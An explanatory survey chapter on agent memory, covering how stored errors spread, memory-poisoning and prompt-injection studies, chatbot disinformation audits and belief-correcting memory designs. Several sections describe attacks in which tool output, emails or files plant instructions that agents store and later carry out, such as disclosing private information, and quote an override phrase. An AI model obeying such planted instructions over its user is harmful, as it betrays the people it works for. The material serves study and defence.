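Many agents store completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, all using GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic.

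Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This alone does not prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A more convincing test let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its own earlier paths with correct ones. The agent performed better at once, and when it stored everything it did, the gap between the two versions grew over time. The errors in the stored paths must have caused the difference, because nothing else had changed.

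They also compared four rules for adding tasks to memory. Every agent began with the same 100 or 180 examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
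| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they stored every task than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two. Selection by a model nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. The last rule imitates a human reviewer who is always right, so its results show the best that selection could achieve. The choice of rule made little difference on network attacks.

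### An illustrative model of the feedback

A simple calculation shows how storing every output can multiply a small error rate. It is an illustration, not a description of any real system. Suppose that an agent gets a share b of its outputs wrong whatever it retrieves. When it would otherwise have been right, a flawed entry spoils its output with probability h. If a share x of the stored entries is flawed, the share of new outputs that are wrong is

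b + (1 − b)hx

The agent stores all of them, so the flawed share of the store changes until it equals the flawed share of new outputs. Setting the expression equal to x gives

x = b ÷ [1 − (1 − b)h]

With b = 5 per cent, the flawed share of the store, x, is eventually about 10 per cent at h = 0.5 and 34 per cent at h = 0.9. At h = 1, where every flawed entry spoils the output, the whole store would eventually be flawed.

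The calculation assumes that

- the agent retrieves one entry per task, and flawed entries come up as often as sound ones;
- b and h never change;
- sound entries do not improve the outputs;
- nobody corrects or deletes anything.

The third assumption is clearly too pessimistic, as the gains from well-chosen examples on hospital records show.

Selective storage changes the result considerably. Suppose a check rejects half of the flawed outputs and accepts all the sound ones. The next table shows the long-run share of wrong outputs, with b still at 5 per cent.

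| Chance that a flawed entry spoils the output | Every output stored (%) | Half of the flawed outputs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 |
| 68% | 14 | 8 |
| 90% | 34 | 9 |

The 10 per cent row uses the rise in failures that Jiang and colleagues found when there was other support for the right answer, and the 68 per cent row uses the rise they found without it. In this model, redundancy alone would reduce wrong outputs from 14 to 6 per cent.

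Even a mediocre check helps a lot here because rejecting an error also prevents its later copies. However, the calculation assumes that the check catches copied errors as easily as new ones. A model that compares an answer with its own memory may catch far fewer copied errors, since each one agrees with the entry it came from.

The damage can also take a long time to appear. At h = 0.9, a store that starts clean and only grows would be about 10 per cent flawed at ten times its original size and 17 per cent flawed at a hundred times. A short trial would therefore give little warning of the eventual 34 per cent.

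### Deleting old examples

Some flawed entries will pass any check, so Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting entries. One rule removed entries that the agent rarely retrieved. Another removed entries that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. A third combined the two. In the table, "model" means that a language model judged success both when adding and when deleting entries, and "known" means that the researchers used the right answers to judge success.

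| Deletion rule | Hospital records, model | Hospital records, known | Driving, model | Driving, known | Network attacks, model | Network attacks, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 50.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Rarely used | 30.3 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Poor results | 32.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Combined | 29.5 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 63.5 |

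Removing rarely used entries shrank the memories by 60 to 85 per cent and changed success rates by no more than 1.5 points. Removing entries with poor results helped all three agents when the researchers knew the right answers. When a model judged the results instead, the same rule reduced success on network attacks by 7.6 points, probably because it removed useful examples.

Judging entries by their results can catch problems that a check at storage would miss. A record may be correct for its own task but mislead the agent on tasks that only look similar. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, and found that the deleted hospital examples were often cases of it.

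### When an error becomes a rule

Deleting an entry does not undo the actions and new entries that the agent has already based on it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two effects of a faulty rule. They use "propagation" more narrowly than it is used above, to mean that the agent retrieves the rule and acts on it. In "reproduction", the agent later draws lessons from the record of those actions and writes the same error into a new rule.

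Suppose a household agent has the rule "Look for the microwave in the cabinets". It searches every cabinet, then finds the microwave on the counter and completes the task. It may later infer the rule "Search the cabinets before heating food" from this success. If somebody then deletes the first rule, the second rule and the record of the search remain, and the agent could write another such rule from that record. To find rules derived from the first one, a system needs to record which rules were in the context during each task and which tasks each new rule came from.

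Wang and colleagues break the process down into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the agent draws a new rule from records made with a faulty rule in the context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and η the chance that the system stores it. The probability of all three is

q × α × η

Maintenance can reduce any of these. The proposed design, Anti-Persistence, sets η to zero. The agent keeps records of its attempts and their outcomes, writes temporary guidance from them when that seems useful, and discards the guidance after the task.

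They tested it on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks, with three open models and ten rounds of learning. Average success on new tasks was 59.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for agents that kept and reused only the records, 49.0 per cent for those that used only stored rules, and 49.3 per cent for those that used both. Adding stored rules to the records therefore made the agents worse on average.

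The most direct comparison changed only whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it for reuse.

| Model and task | Guidance stored (%) | Guidance discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the stored rules was better in all four cases, but this does not prove that errors were producing new errors. Stored rules might also do harm because the agent keeps reusing bad ones, or because the rules no longer suit the task.

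An audit of the rules' ancestry offers some further support for reproduction. The researchers marked a rule as suspect if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 points. But some rules may have looked bad because the agent used them on harder tasks, and the results do not include the number of rules in each group. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only an association, and nobody has yet isolated reproduction as the mechanism, though it remains plausible.

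Discarding every rule also loses the benefit of the good ones. In a test on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded on 23 per cent without rules, 40 per cent with correct rules (about five more tasks) and 20 per cent with incorrect ones (about one fewer). The test measured only the rules' immediate effect, not what the agent would have learned from tasks it had performed under the incorrect rules.

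## Can people plant errors in the store, and has it happened?

Someone could get chatbots to credit Hitchcock with *2001* by planting the claim in text that the chatbots later fetch, without access to any model. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately placing false or harmful text in a store so that a model will use it. It works well in the laboratory. People also appear to be trying it on public chatbots, but it is much less clear how many answers they have changed.

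### Who can write to the store

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but they cannot be sure that a chatbot's search tool will fetch it. Only people with permission can edit a shared document base, such as a company's internal wiki, so its owner can reduce the risk of planted errors by limiting who has that permission.

An external memory is harder to protect from planted errors because the assistant itself writes the entries. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) lists ordinary sources of such errors, including a web page the assistant browses, the output of a tool it uses, and a note from another assistant that shares the memory.

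Someone can plant an error without ever dealing with the assistant directly. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from RAGSTRESS, gives the example of an email that misstates how a user wants invoices handled. An assistant without a memory might wrongly forward one invoice, but one that stores the false preference may forward every later invoice as well. Deleting the email would not help, because the memory has its own copy.

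### How much false text is enough?

The best-known attack on document stores is PoisonedRAG, presented at a security conference in 2025. According to Karunanidhi's summary, planting five texts per question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The experiment used a fixed collection of documents and assumed that the attacker could add to it, so the 90 per cent figure does not account for the difficulty of getting the texts in.

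PoisonedRAG did much less damage when Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, adapted it to two memory systems, A-Mem and Mem0. In tests with three open models and questions about long conversations, it lowered the systems' F1 scores by 4 to 13 per cent. The paper's own method lowered the scores by 40 to 52 per cent with one false entry per question, and by 47 to 62 per cent with two.

These percentages measure how much the score fell, whereas PoisonedRAG's 90 per cent measures how often the attacker's answer appeared, so they are not comparable. The systems were also weak before any attack. Mem0 with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored only 23.6 out of 100.

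Fetching more entries did not reduce the harm from false ones. When that system fetched 30 entries instead of 10, its score rose from 23.6 to 25.6 with a clean memory, but fell from 12.0 to 10.2 with one false entry per question. The larger search found more genuine entries, but also more of the planted ones.

Whether a planted error changes a model's answer depends largely on whether the model already knows the answer. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) put false statements into an agent's memory and then asked it 266 multiple-choice questions on computing. Across four models, about 8 per cent of the answers changed. GPT-5.4 mini, which had answered over 98 per cent of the questions correctly with a clean memory, changed one answer. Phi3-14B, a small open model, changed 57. These counts include any change of answer, even one that might have happened if the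 question had simply been asked again.

Knowledge from training doesn't help a model answer questions about the user. Karunanidhi tested 120 such questions, such as how many Spotify playlists the user has. The correct answers were in long chat histories, and for each question Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer. These made up only 1.2 per cent of the memory. The answering model, Claude Sonnet 5, could use only the 15 best-matching entries. Its accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

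A false entry ranked first for every question, and on average three of the 15 entries were false. The genuine evidence was usually among the 15 too, since the search found it for 99 per cent of the questions in a closely related test. However, the model often failed to use it.

### Damage without the attacker's answer

Most studies of poisoning report the attack success rate, meaning how often the system gives the answer that the attacker wanted. Karunanidhi objects that this rate can be low even when the memory has become useless. If planted entries crowd out the genuine ones, the model may refuse to answer or make some unrelated mistake, and neither counts as a success for the attacker. The alternative measure is utility retained:

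utility retained = accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy with a clean memory

In the playlist test this was 30 ÷ 85, or 35 per cent. Karunanidhi says the planted answers account for only part of the loss but gives no figure, so the test does not show how much damage came from crowding out.

Piehl and colleagues provide better evidence that this can happen. In one condition, they added entries made of jumbled words. With Llama 3.2 3B, these lowered Mem0's score by 38 per cent and A-Mem's by 6 per cent. An attack success rate would not have captured this loss, because the entries contained no false answer for the model to repeat. The difference between the two systems suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on how a memory stores and selects its entries.

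### Screening entries and ranking them by source

One defence is to check each entry before storing it. Karunanidhi tested a system called Aegis, which screens entries in four stages for planted instructions, leaked passwords and similar material. In its best configuration, the screen caught 83 per cent of the planted instructions in a standard test set. It refused none of the 360 false entries.

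An instruction such as "ignore your earlier orders" has a recognisable form, but "You have 15 playlists" looks the same whether it is true or false. To detect the error, the screen would need the right number. A stricter screen of the same kind would probably not help, and it could reject more harmless text. In *Utility Under Attack*, the version that caught 83 per cent of the instructions had a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent on harmless text containing suspicious words. The 1.5 per cent rate given in the abstract is for a simpler version that caught 62 per cent.

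Aegis also ranks entries partly by source. Each entry has a trust value *t*, which is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted outside sources. Leaving out some smaller terms, the ranking score is

score = a × similarity + b × t

where *a* and *b* are weights that the developer sets. The product shipped with *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.15, so an outside entry lost 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points to a trusted one. But the false entries matched the questions more closely than the genuine ones did, by 0.32 on the similarity scale, which gained them 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 points. They still came out ahead.

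With *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.35, the penalty rises to 0.245 and the gain falls to 0.144, so the genuine entry wins. The table shows accuracy under different conditions.

| What the memory contained | No ranking by source (%) | Original weights (%) | Stronger weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entries only | 85.0 | – | – |
| Genuine entries, plus false ones from outside | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
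| As above, with a fifth of the irrelevant genuine entries also labelled as outside material | 31.7 | – | 70.0 |
| No false entries, but the right answers labelled as outside material | 85.8 | – | 4.2 |

The original weights made no measurable difference. The stronger weighting helped against false entries, but it made the memory nearly useless when the right answers came from outside (last row). In that case the search did not return the relevant entry for any of the 120 questions. The failure was visible, though, because 96 per cent of the replies said that the memory did not contain the answer.

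The 70 per cent in the third row is also too favourable. The harmless outside entries in that test never contained the answer, so ranking outside entries lower removed distractions as well as falsehoods.

A real memory would fall somewhere between these cases. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the useful evidence came from outside, the stronger weighting would lose about a tenth of the answerable questions, and suggests limiting the share of outside entries instead of lowering their scores. The test covers one answering model and one product, which belongs to Karunanidhi's own company. The results are so unfavourable to the product that bias in its favour is not much of a worry.

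### When a memory stores an instruction

Planted text can also tell an agent what to do. This is a different harm from a wrong answer, but researchers have followed planted instructions through memory more closely than planted facts. Yang and colleagues gave an agent series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In the first task, one tool returned text containing an attacker's instruction. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks while the researchers recorded

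- insertion: whether any version of the instruction entered the memory;
- retrieval: whether the system fetched it for a later task;
- persistence: whether the fetched text came from the original entry;
- propagation: whether it came from a later entry to which the instruction had spread;
- behaviour: whether the agent carried out the instruction in a later task.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, when all the tasks in a series were of the same kind. The last column shows results after the researchers refined the instruction for each system.

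| Memory system | Instruction entered memory (% of series) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Carried out (% of later tasks) | Carried out after refinement (% of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Four of the systems stored the planted instruction almost every time, but they retrieved it at very different rates. Graphiti kept full records of events, but its search returned short statements about how things are related, which often left the instruction out. When a system retrieved the instruction, the agent carried it out in only about a quarter of those tasks, or a seventh with Mem0. Counting poisoned entries in a memory would therefore greatly overstate their effect on the agent's behaviour.

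The instruction also spread to later entries, as the accidental errors in the previous chapter could. Those entries were involved in 18 to 40 per cent of the retrievals, depending on the system, and in 37 to 63 per cent after refinement.

Ordinary conversations already in memory gave some protection. When each series began with about 50 of them and mixed all four kinds of task, the agent carried out the planted instruction in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, it still did so at least once in 45 per cent of the series. With A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0, poisoning also made the agent worse at recalling the earlier conversations, although the planted instruction was unrelated to them.

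### A warning works best before the entry is stored

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested whether telling an agent to be careful would help. They used OpenClaw and Claude Code, two programs that give a language model tools, files and a lasting memory. Both ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so the results do not cover Anthropic's own models.

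A user gave the agent a text, image or PDF and asked a harmless question about it. The material also contained a request to remember a rule that would make the agent disclose private information later. On average, Claude Code stored the rule 67 per cent of the time and OpenClaw 74 per cent. In later sessions that began with the rule in memory, Claude Code acted on it 82 per cent of the time and OpenClaw 56 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall rate of 55 per cent for Claude Code and 41 per cent for OpenClaw.

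The rule did not reliably fade with use. After five harmless exchanges, Claude Code still acted on the calendar version of the rule 93 per cent of the time, down from 97. The drop was larger in other cases, such as OpenClaw's email version, where the rate fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

The researchers then added a warning before and after each user request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside material unless the user confirmed them, and to ask before disclosing anything because of a stored rule. They tested the warning only on the calendar task.

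| Outcome | Claude Code, no warning (%) | Claude Code, warning (%) | OpenClaw, no warning (%) | OpenClaw, warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored a rule from an image | 65.6 | 2.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Stored a rule from a PDF | 83.3 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Stored a rule from plain text | 96.7 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Acted on a rule already in memory | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 96.7 |

The warning almost entirely stopped the agents from storing rules found in images and PDFs, but it was much less effective for plain text. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent has to open an image or PDF with a tool, which makes it easier to recognise the contents as outside material, while plain text goes straight into the context alongside the user's own words.

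Once the rule was in memory, the warning made almost no difference. (OpenClaw's rate without a warning is 87.8 per cent in the main results, not 97.8, but the warning did not help on that figure either.) One likely reason is that the stored rule looked like the user's own preference. Asking the user before saving anything from outside would probably help more than asking the agent to be suspicious of its memory later, at least if the user reads the request.

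### Audits of public chatbots

The attackers in the laboratory studies were researchers, so those studies show only what could happen. Evidence about real attempts comes mostly from audits of how chatbots handle false news stories. The longest series of audits is by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Many of them gained access to live web search between those dates.

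| Audit | Repeated the false claim (%) | Gave no answer (%) | Corrected the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The last column for the two August audits is what remains after subtracting the other two columns. Repeated falsehoods nearly doubled, as the title says, but correct replies also rose by 14 points, because the chatbots had stopped refusing. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26 to 35 per cent, which is still a real deterioration but much less than a doubling.

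NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer more questions about the news but also exposed them to unreliable sites. This is plausible, but the models changed in other ways during the year, and NewsGuard did not test the same model with search switched off.

The results also vary a great deal from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found false claims in 20 per cent of replies from 11 chatbots, a month before the 35 per cent result. Each audit uses just ten false claims, so the choice of claims probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of a little over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

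These rates do not estimate what ordinary users see. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the August 2025 audit put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to get round safeguards.

The American broadcaster NPR left out the third kind in a test it ran with NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put these questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

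The chatbots also left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries shown above search results did so more often. The comparison is loose because a page of search results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

Meta AI repeated a planted story when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

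### Did the Pravda network change any answers?

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard believes the sites exist mainly to get false claims into the material that chatbots retrieve, not to win over human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

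Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of the replies repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly when a search finds little reliable material on the subject, a gap known as a data void.

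The two results may not conflict, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and the two studies used different questions. Both studies are small, so neither the one-third figure nor the 5 per cent figure is a general rate. NPR's report cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that gives the idea of data voids some support. In it, inaccurate answers were more common where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

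An error that comes from a data void may still be the result of manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these voids. The void would then explain why an attempt succeeded, but not whether anyone had made one. One possible remedy is to publish a reliable article on the neglected subject, which would give the chatbot something better to retrieve.

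None of these audits shows that the Pravda network caused a false answer. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found it elsewhere. The model may also have learned the claim in training rather than from a search. A link to a Pravda page in the answer is better evidence, but the model might have said the same without that page. Measuring the network's effect would require asking the same chatbot the same questions with the network's pages available and then blocked, with enough repeats to allow for chance, and no published audit seems to have done this.

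Attempts to plant entries in assistants' memories are harder still to study from outside, because each user's memory is private. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, as a sign that the threat exists outside the laboratory. The post is about "AI recommendation poisoning", which suggests a commercial motive. But an attempt to plant an entry must succeed at several further steps before it changes a recommendation. In the MemoryDojo test, the agent acted on the planted instruction in only a minority of later tasks. To learn how many users had received different advice, researchers would need to count attempts on real assistants and also check what the assistants did afterwards.

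## Can a memory check and correct what it holds?

If a memory contains both "Kubrick directed *2001*" and "Hitchcock directed *2001*", a program can detect the clash using only the rule that a film has one director. Deciding which entry to remove is harder. Researchers have tried comparing each entry with the rest of the memory, with the text it came from, and with information about its source.

### BeliefBank

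Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, compared a model's stored answers with one another. Their model, Macaw, was a small question-answering system that made some strange mistakes. It answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, and it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. They left the model as it was and corrected its stored answers instead:

1. The model answers a batch of yes-or-no questions. The system stores each answer as a sentence, a label (true or false) and the model's confidence, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The researchers call this a belief.
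2. The system compares the beliefs with a list of rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Breaking a rule carries a penalty.
3. Reversing a belief also carries a penalty, which grows with the model's confidence. A program called a solver finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, and the system updates the memory to match.
4. When the next batch arrives, the system adds three stored beliefs to each question, choosing those that a wrong answer would contradict most strongly. Once reminded that a swallow is not a fish, the model correctly said that it has no gills.

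The solver can reverse old beliefs at any time, but the model never answers the old questions again.

One of the paper's examples shows how the solver chooses. The model had answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose that its confidence was 0.8 for plant, 0.9 for tree and 0.9 for vertebrate. One rule says that every tree is a plant. Two more say that a plant is not a vertebrate and that a vertebrate is not a plant. Each rule carries a penalty of 1. (The confidences and penalties are invented.)

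| Beliefs reversed | Penalty for reversals | Penalty for broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Plant | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Plant and tree | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The other four combinations carry penalties of at least 1.8, so the solver's output is correct: a pine is not a vertebrate. Without the belief about trees, the solver would have wrongly reversed "plant" instead. The penalty for that would have been 0.8, compared with 0.9 for reversing "vertebrate", because the model was slightly more confident in the error.

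Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the beliefs obey, which differs from agreement between answers to reworded questions. They measured accuracy with an F1 score out of 100. The table shows the results after all the questions had been asked.

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Rules obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With related beliefs added to questions | 79.5 | 81.0 |
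| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Adding beliefs about other animals or plants made no significant difference, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. Corrected beliefs also worked better than uncorrected ones. When the researchers asked every question again and showed the model its original, uncorrected answers to the other questions, accuracy reached only 74.5.

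However, the gain in accuracy was partly built into the test. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived other labels from the solver's own rules, so a system that obeys those rules is bound to agree with much of the answer key. The 12,525 facts covered only 85 animals and plants, and the 2,612 rules came from existing databases, with some filtering by hand. A general assistant would need rules for films, medicines and its users' jobs, and a reliable way to recognise when a rule applies to a sentence.

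Even in this small domain, the solver sometimes reversed correct beliefs. The model answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice, have tails and share other traits with cats. Each clue was weak, but together they outweighed the rule against a rat being a cat. Adding beliefs to the questions could also spread a mistake. After the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, that answer led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

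In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised both final scores by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### Checking a fact before storing it

To keep false entries out of memory, *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) adds a check between extraction and storage. In the paper's example, a text says Alice graduated in 2012, but a model extracts "Alice graduated in 2015". The false entry is as relevant, new and recent as the true one would be, so a system that selects entries on those grounds would keep it.

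ConsistencyGate gives a model the candidate fact and the source text, and asks it to rate how strongly the text supports the fact on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The system repeats the question five times and stores the fact only if the average score is at least 0.7. A fact with scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would be stored, because its average is exactly 0.7.

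Zhang and Li tested this on three sets of facts, each half true and half false. One set came from five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft log. The other two came from real conversations, and a model made the false facts by changing one detail, such as the country somebody had moved from. The last column of the table shows what percentage of the facts that passed the check were false. It would have been 50 per cent if the system had stored everything. The share of false facts that were stored can be calculated from the other two columns.

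| Model and test | True facts stored (%) | False facts stored (%) | False share of stored facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, invented texts | 100 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, long conversations | 58 | 30 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, conversations about personal details | 93 | 54 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, invented texts | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long conversations | 68 | 16 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, conversations about personal details | 93 | 44 | 32.1 |

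The check was almost perfect on the invented texts, but Zhang and Li rightly treat that as an upper limit. Some of the false facts in those texts even ended with a clause that contradicted them. On the long conversations, Qwen rejected 42 per cent of the true facts, and on the personal details it accepted more than half of the false ones. The two conversation tests are small, with 50 and 41 pairs of facts.

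These tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers had already stored the true version of every fact in the memories the system checked each candidate against. For the same reason, the tests cannot show whether the check improves answers to later questions. The researchers could measure this on the invented texts, where the F1 score for answers rose from 0.47 to 0.84 with Qwen.

Asking more times barely helped. With a threshold that varied with the size of the memory, one question per fact left 6.9 per cent of Qwen's stored facts false on the invented texts, and ten questions left 5.6 per cent. With Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 0.2 per cent either way. A simple way to see why is to treat each score as

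score = correct score + the model's usual error + random error

Averaging K independent scores divides the typical random error by √K, so five questions cut it by more than half. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs in every score. Qwen gave the true statement "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" an average score of 0 because the memory mentioned the trip only indirectly. A model that misreads an indirect statement the same way every time will reject the fact however often the system asks.

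Rejecting a true fact may be worse than it looks, because the system may have no other record of it. Zhang and Li recommend the method more for documents and tool output than for long conversations, where people often leave facts implicit or spread them over many remarks.

### Keeping several answers open

A memory that can only store or reject a fact cannot record doubt about it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fails several times to reach an online service and stores "API X failed". It then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the fault was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would also keep "API X is limiting requests" as a possible explanation, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

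BeliefMem extracts possible conclusions from each conversation or task, along with a model's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports each one. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support of strength *s* changes the score to

new score = 1 − (1 − old score)(1 − s)

with a maximum of 0.99. If new evidence supports a different conclusion on the same matter, the old one drops to 0.25, and the system keeps its previous version for questions about the past. When a question comes in, the model sees up to four competing conclusions with their scores.

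Suppose that "Hitchcock directed *2001*" starts with a score of 0.7 and the user repeats the claim with a strength of 0.5. The score becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. After five repetitions it reaches the maximum of 0.99, even if the user relied on the same film blog each time, because the formula treats every repetition as separate evidence.

The rule for contradictions has the opposite weakness, because it tends to favour the latest claim, however much support the other had built up. One remark in favour of Kubrick would cut Hitchcock's score from 0.99 to 0.25, and one more in favour of Hitchcock would cut Kubrick's in turn. The scores are also not true probabilities, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, and those for competing conclusions need not add up to 1.

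BeliefMem still did well in their tests. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, its average F1 score with GPT-4o was 42.9, against 39.7 for Mem0, the next best system. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an agent completed 58.7 per cent of its tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0 per cent with ReadAgent, the next best memory system, and 22.4 per cent without memory.

It is less certain that the competing conclusions produced these gains. In a version with half as many examples in memory, success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9 to 28.7 per cent when the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion on each matter. But four of the six ordinary memory systems in the main comparison did better than 28.7 per cent, although they too store single conclusions, so the change may have damaged BeliefMem in some other way. Showing all the conclusions without their scores gave 51.8 per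 cent, so on this task the alternatives seem to have mattered more than their scores.

In a separate, direct test of correction, Liao and colleagues took 102 badly wrong entries that ranked high in searches while the right conclusion did not appear in the results. They then made ten updates using a mix of correct and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that kept one conclusion per case. This is better evidence for the idea, although half of the available observations were correct, and an agent that has stopped trying a service may receive none.

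### Weighing a claim by its source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a system called Nous, which also keeps several possible values for each fact. An entry about someone's employer might give one company a probability of 87 per cent, another 8 per cent and "unknown" 5 per cent. Each new claim changes these probabilities according to its reliability *r*. With two possible values, the odds in favour of the claimed value change as follows:

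new odds = old odds × r ÷ (1 − r)

At a reliability of 0.8 the odds become four times as high, and at 0.5 they stay the same.

The full Nous method made no useful difference on ordinary conversations. On 385 LoCoMo questions, a model judged 69.6 per cent of the answers correct with the full method and 72.5 per cent when Nous simply kept the newest value. On a stricter measure of word overlap, the two were practically equal. Singh explains that most facts in LoCoMo appear once or change cleanly, so there is little conflicting evidence to weigh. Nous had also given every claim the same reliability.

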